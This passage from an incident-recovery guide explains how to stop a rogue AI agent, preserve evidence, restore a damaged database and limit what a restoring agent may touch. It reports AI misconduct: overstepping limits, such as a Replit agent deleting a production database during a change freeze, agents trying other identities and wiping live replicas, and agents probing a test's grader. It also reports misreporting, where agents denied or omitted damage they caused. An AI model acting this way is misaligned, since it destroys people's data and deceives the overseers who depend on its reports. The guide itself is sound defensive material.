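| 3. Protect the remaining copies | Clean-up jobs and expiry dates keep running | The last clean copy expires during the investigation |
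| 4. Work out from the data what changed | The answer determines which restore point to use | Staff spend hours restoring a copy that is already damaged |
| 5. Restore into a clean environment | The damaged system holds evidence and perhaps the newest work | The restore overwrites both |
| 6. Check the result | Mistakes are cheap to fix before customers return | New orders pile up on top of bad data |
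| 7. Reconnect services one at a time | Email and payment programs act on whatever the database contains | The company pays its suppliers twice |

### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

To stop an agent, staff have to end the program that runs it. The agent may not obey a message telling it to stop, and other sessions of the same agent won't receive the message. Staff should also pause the agent's scheduled jobs and any changes waiting in the deployment pipeline, then save its logs and session history somewhere it can't write to.

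Suppose they skip the second step and start restoring into the production account at 5:30 p.m. The copy finishes shortly after 11 p.m. At midnight, another scheduled session of the agent looks for unused storage. It finds the restored database, which looks abandoned because nobody has reconnected the applications yet, and deletes it.

After revoking the agent's own role, staff should also change every password and token on the list from the permission search described earlier, because the agent may have read any of them. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to expect that an agent will try other identities when a database refuses its own, and to make sure default superuser logins don't work.

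Deleting a key may not end sessions already opened with it. On AWS, a temporary login to a role can last up to 12 hours unless an administrator blocks older sessions. Staff should make these changes from a device that has never run the agent.

Changing shared passwords will break any application that still uses the old ones, which hardly matters if the database is gone. If production is still partly working, staff can cut off the agent's own access immediately and change the shared passwords over the next hour, one application at a time.

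### Copying the evidence before examining it

Staff should suspend automatic clean-up and extend the retention of the surviving copies. If any part of the damaged system still exists, they should copy it before running diagnostic tools, because some tools change what they examine.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this mistake when testing how well agents repair computing infrastructure. One task involved a damaged SQLite database with a write-ahead log, a file where the database records recent changes before adding them to its main file. The log held the data needed for the repair, but opening the database could make SQLite process the log and discard that data. *InfraBench* tested 18 configurations, each pairing an agent program with a model, and 13 made this kind of mistake at least once.

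Some undo features expire quickly. ClickHouse, for example, allows eight minutes to restore a dropped table. One person should therefore check for such features as soon as the agent has stopped, while others revoke its credentials.

### Finding out what changed

An agent's answer about what it did may be wrong, although asking it is the quickest way to find out. Kaya and colleagues describe a case from July 2025, when the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted his application's production database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data.

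In an experiment by Kaya and colleagues, agents missed or denied the change in at least 26 of the 616 reports they wrote after causing damage (about 4%). The true number may be higher because the researchers did not reread the reports that had passed their automatic check. An agent's report can be a useful lead, but staff need to confirm it and look for anything it leaves out.

The example company can instead compare what remains of production with its last restore point, much as the experiment's scoring program compared each database before and after a trial. The comparison should cover accounts, permissions and settings as well as data. Staff should also check the cloud provider's log for every action by the agent's role. The previous section explains how to use the results to choose a clean restore point.

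### Changes that survive a restore

Restoring a database replaces only what the backup contains, so in the scripted tests by Kaya and colleagues, an unwanted superuser (an account with full control of the database server) survived the restore on MySQL and MariaDB.

MySQL and MariaDB keep user accounts in a system database, separate from the company's own data. The researchers' backup was a dump of only the application's databases. They restored it onto the same server and replayed the log of later changes up to just before the mistake. This brought back the customers and orders but left the server's accounts unchanged. A dump that includes accounts may not help either, because MySQL's option for replacing accounts during a restore affects only those listed in the dump, so the new superuser would remain.

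On PostgreSQL, the researchers restored the whole server, including its accounts, from a physical backup to a moment before the mistake. This removed the superuser. They did not test a physical backup on MySQL or MariaDB.

Restoring onto a new server leaves out an unwanted account if the backup was made before the account existed. But replaying the log too far could create it again, so staff should still compare the server's accounts with a list of people and programs that need access.

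An agent with broad permissions can also make changes outside the database, where no database restore will reach them.

| Change | Where it remains | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new cloud role or access token | The provider's identity service | List every identity created since the agent's session began |
| An edited configuration file | The code repository | Compare it with the version from before the session |
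| A new scheduled job | A server or cloud service | Review all jobs before switching any back on |
| A shorter retention period for future backups | The backup system's settings | Compare the settings with the written policy |
| Wrong entries in a search index | A separate search system | Rebuild the index from the restored database |

A restore can also bring back an old weakness. If the restored database stores a superuser's password in a settings table, as in the experiment, staff have to change that password on the new server and remove it from the table before any agent connects.

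### How long the example company would be offline

Copying the company's 10 terabytes at 500 megabytes per second takes about 5.6 hours. The table's times for the other jobs are rough guesses, which the company should replace with measurements from a rehearsal.

| Job | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent and revoke credentials | 1 |
| Protect the copies and work out what changed | 2 |
| Copy the data | 5.6 |
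| Rebuild networks, keys and configuration | 3 |
| Check the restored system | 3 |
| Reconnect services | 1 |
| Total, one job at a time | 15.6 |
| Total, rebuilding during the copy | 12.6 |

If the agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the company can be running again at about 5:40 a.m. at the earliest, assuming the database can accept data as fast as the network delivers it. The server usually has to load each record from the export and rebuild the indexes that make searches fast. If it can load only 200 megabytes per second, this step takes 13.9 hours and the whole recovery takes almost 21. The company also loses up to a week of orders because its surviving exports are weekly.

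Rebuilding infrastructure after an incident depends on having a record of how it was configured. According to *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev's Terraform files described DataTalks.Club's infrastructure, so he could rebuild everything except the data fairly quickly while he waited for AWS to recover it. A company that set up its network by hand, with no record of the settings, would have to reconstruct every firewall rule from memory.

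The new servers need permission to decrypt the backup, and the applications need new passwords because staff have just revoked the old ones. Staff also have to point the company's web addresses at the new servers, and some visitors' computers will still be directed to the old ones for a while.

Waiting for other people can take longer than any of this. DataTalks.Club spent nearly all of its 24-hour recovery waiting for AWS. Grigorev says in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that his support plan didn't let him open a technical ticket, so he had to upgrade before he could report the loss. A company can check in advance what its plan allows.

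To save time, one person could start copying the most likely restore point while another is still revoking credentials, as long as the copy goes to an account the agent can't reach. If the investigation later shows that it was the wrong restore point, they will have wasted some hours of copying but won't have lost any data.

### A nightly restore test

A company that has never restored a backup doesn't know whether its figures are realistic, or whether the backup works at all. Grigorev now tests his every night:

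1. At 2 a.m., AWS takes the usual automated backup.
2. At about 3 a.m., a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. A second program counts the rows in one table to confirm that the database answers queries.
4. If the check passes, the workflow stops the new database, so that Grigorev pays for its storage but not for computing.
5. The workflow deletes the previous night's test database.

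The daily restore shows that the backup works and how long restoring it takes. It also leaves a recent copy that Grigorev can start if production fails. He can test his separate nightly export too, using a script that turns it into a working database on his own computer.

A row count alone is a weak check. A better test would also compare the count with the previous night's, look for a record from the last few hours, and run the checks for silent corruption. Grigorev also still uses a single AWS account, so the standby copy shares a failure domain with the original.

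The example company would need more than half an hour for such a test. It could restore the whole database once a month and a few important tables every night. The monthly test should use only the people, passwords and documents that would be available after an attack. If the restore instructions are on a wiki that runs in production, the company will then discover the problem during a test instead of a real emergency.

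### GitLab, January 2017

An incident at GitLab, which hosts software projects, showed what can happen when nobody tests their backups. Late on 31 January 2017, an engineer was trying to fix a replica that had fallen behind the main database. He meant to empty the replica's data folder so that copying could start again, but he ran the delete command on the main server. He stopped it within seconds, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained.

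GitLab's own postmortem and the notes it published during the recovery describe what staff found when they looked for a backup:

| Protection | Condition |
|---|---|
| Regular database dumps | The storage bucket was empty, because the dump program was too old for the database and kept failing |
| Email warnings about failed dumps | The receiving mail system rejected them |
| Cloud disk snapshots | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers |
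| Replica | Engineers had already emptied it while trying to repair it |
| Daily disk snapshots for the test system | An extra one, made by hand about six hours earlier, was usable |

GitLab restored the manual snapshot, which an engineer had made for unrelated work. The company lost about six hours of changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The restore took more than 18 hours because the copy was on slower machines in another region. At that pace, restoring the example company's 10 terabytes would take 25 days.

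No AI agent was involved, but an agent could easily make the same mistake, because emptying a replica is a normal way to repair one. A nightly restore test would have revealed the empty bucket on the first morning, even though the warning emails never arrived.

### The Swedish television series

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* after its production company, Mastiff, lost the finished edit about a month before the premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relays the original claim, from unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, that Mastiff had let an AI agent into the server and the agent had deleted the whole project.

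TV4's account changed, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an "independently acting" agent was responsible, which left open whether a person had been directing one. TV4 later said its investigation had found the "human factor" at Mastiff responsible, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

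| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The finished edit disappeared and the series moved to 2027 | Confirmed by TV4 |
| The raw footage survived | Stated by TV4's programme director |
| Mastiff's backup did not work | Stated by TV4's programme director |
| An AI agent deleted the edit | Claimed by unnamed sources, denied by TV4 |
| A person deleted it by mistake | TV4's conclusion, with no details of what the person did |
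| Why the backup failed | Not explained in any of the reports |

Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, treats TV4's denial as settling the matter. The denial is the best evidence available, although TV4's earlier answers were less definite and the reports give only the investigation's conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody has reported what the supposed agent was doing on the server. Little can therefore be learned about agents from this case.

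This case is more informative about backups because TV4 itself admits that one failed. The backup job may have stopped months earlier, or the same command may have deleted the copy, but there is no evidence for either explanation. Örn reports the loss of several hundred days of work. Mastiff can remake the series from the raw footage, but only by repeating that work. A company should therefore back up finished work as carefully as the material it came from.

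### Agents as restorers

There is a good case for having an agent repair what another agent broke. At 3 a.m., when the only engineer on duty has just woken up, an agent can already be reading the documentation, comparing two databases and rebuilding a network from configuration files. Gao and colleagues provide evidence that agents are often good at such work.

In one test, agents had full administrator rights on 12 damaged or unfinished systems, usually for 30 minutes, and three attempts at each task. The best configuration, Claude Code with Fable 5, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. The 36 attempts cost about $58 in total, or $1.61 each, which is less than an outage can cost a company every second.

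The agents were much better at getting a service running than at cleaning up afterwards. Across all configurations, they passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. In one task based on a real incident at a university computing centre, the agents usually fixed the fault but left a marker showing the incident as still open.

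Some agents also destroyed data in the systems they were supposed to repair. In tasks with Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of data on several machines, agents deleted live data from a replica or wiped a machine to force it to rejoin the others. A machine can rejoin successfully even if the original data is lost. Grok 4.5 with Cursor, the second-best configuration overall, made one of the three deletions flagged in the study, so a high average score doesn't rule out this mistake.

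The sample is too small to show how often it happens. A language model reviewed the agents' 16,511 commands and flagged only 27. Of those, 22 were attempts to inspect the test's grading system and three were destructive deletions. Gao and colleagues had logs for 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts and warn that an unflagged action isn't necessarily safe. The clean-up results come from only two tasks. Seven of the 12 tasks concerned distributed systems, and none used a cloud provider's managed services. The researchers tested no OpenAI models.

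Every attempt in the test started with a freshly built system, so an agent that destroyed the data on its first try could try again. But a company doing a real restore usually has one damaged system and perhaps one good backup. It can allow retries by having the agent work only on copies. If the agent ruins a copy, the company loses the hours spent making it but can start again.

### What a restoring agent may do

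The restoring agent should be a new session with new credentials, working in a recovery account that contains nothing else of value. The session that caused the damage may still be acting on the mistaken belief that led to it. Staff can give the new agent the following permissions until the restore is finished, preferably set to expire automatically.

| The agent needs to | It never needs to |
|---|---|
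| Read the chosen restore point | Delete any backup or change its retention |
| Use the backup's key to decrypt it | Delete, disable or replace that key |
| Create servers and databases in the recovery account, up to a spending limit | Create, change or delete anything in production |
| Write to the restored copy | Write to the damaged original |
| Read a copy of the logs | Change or delete the original logs |
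| Use passwords made for the recovery account | Reset passwords or create identities elsewhere |
| Run the checks and read their results | Edit the checks |
| Propose the switch back to production | Carry it out, or send emails and payments |

Companies may find it hard to deny the agent permission to delete, because a failed restore leaves behind half-finished databases that cost money. The agent can have that permission in the recovery account, where everything is a copy. In production, a person should delete any leftover databases, ideally the next day, when the company has a fresh backup and the staff have slept. After DataTalks.Club's recovery, for example, Grigorev had to delete an empty database he had created while waiting, and he took care not to confuse it with the restored one.

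Before customers return, staff should add the restored database to the backup schedule, make a first backup and copy it to the separate account. A restored database often has a new name, so the old schedule may not include it. Staff can then restart the system once to check that the repair lasts, open it for reading, and then allow new orders. Payments and emails should wait until somebody has compared the restored records with the bank's. Staff should turn maintenance agents back on last, with fewer permissions than before.
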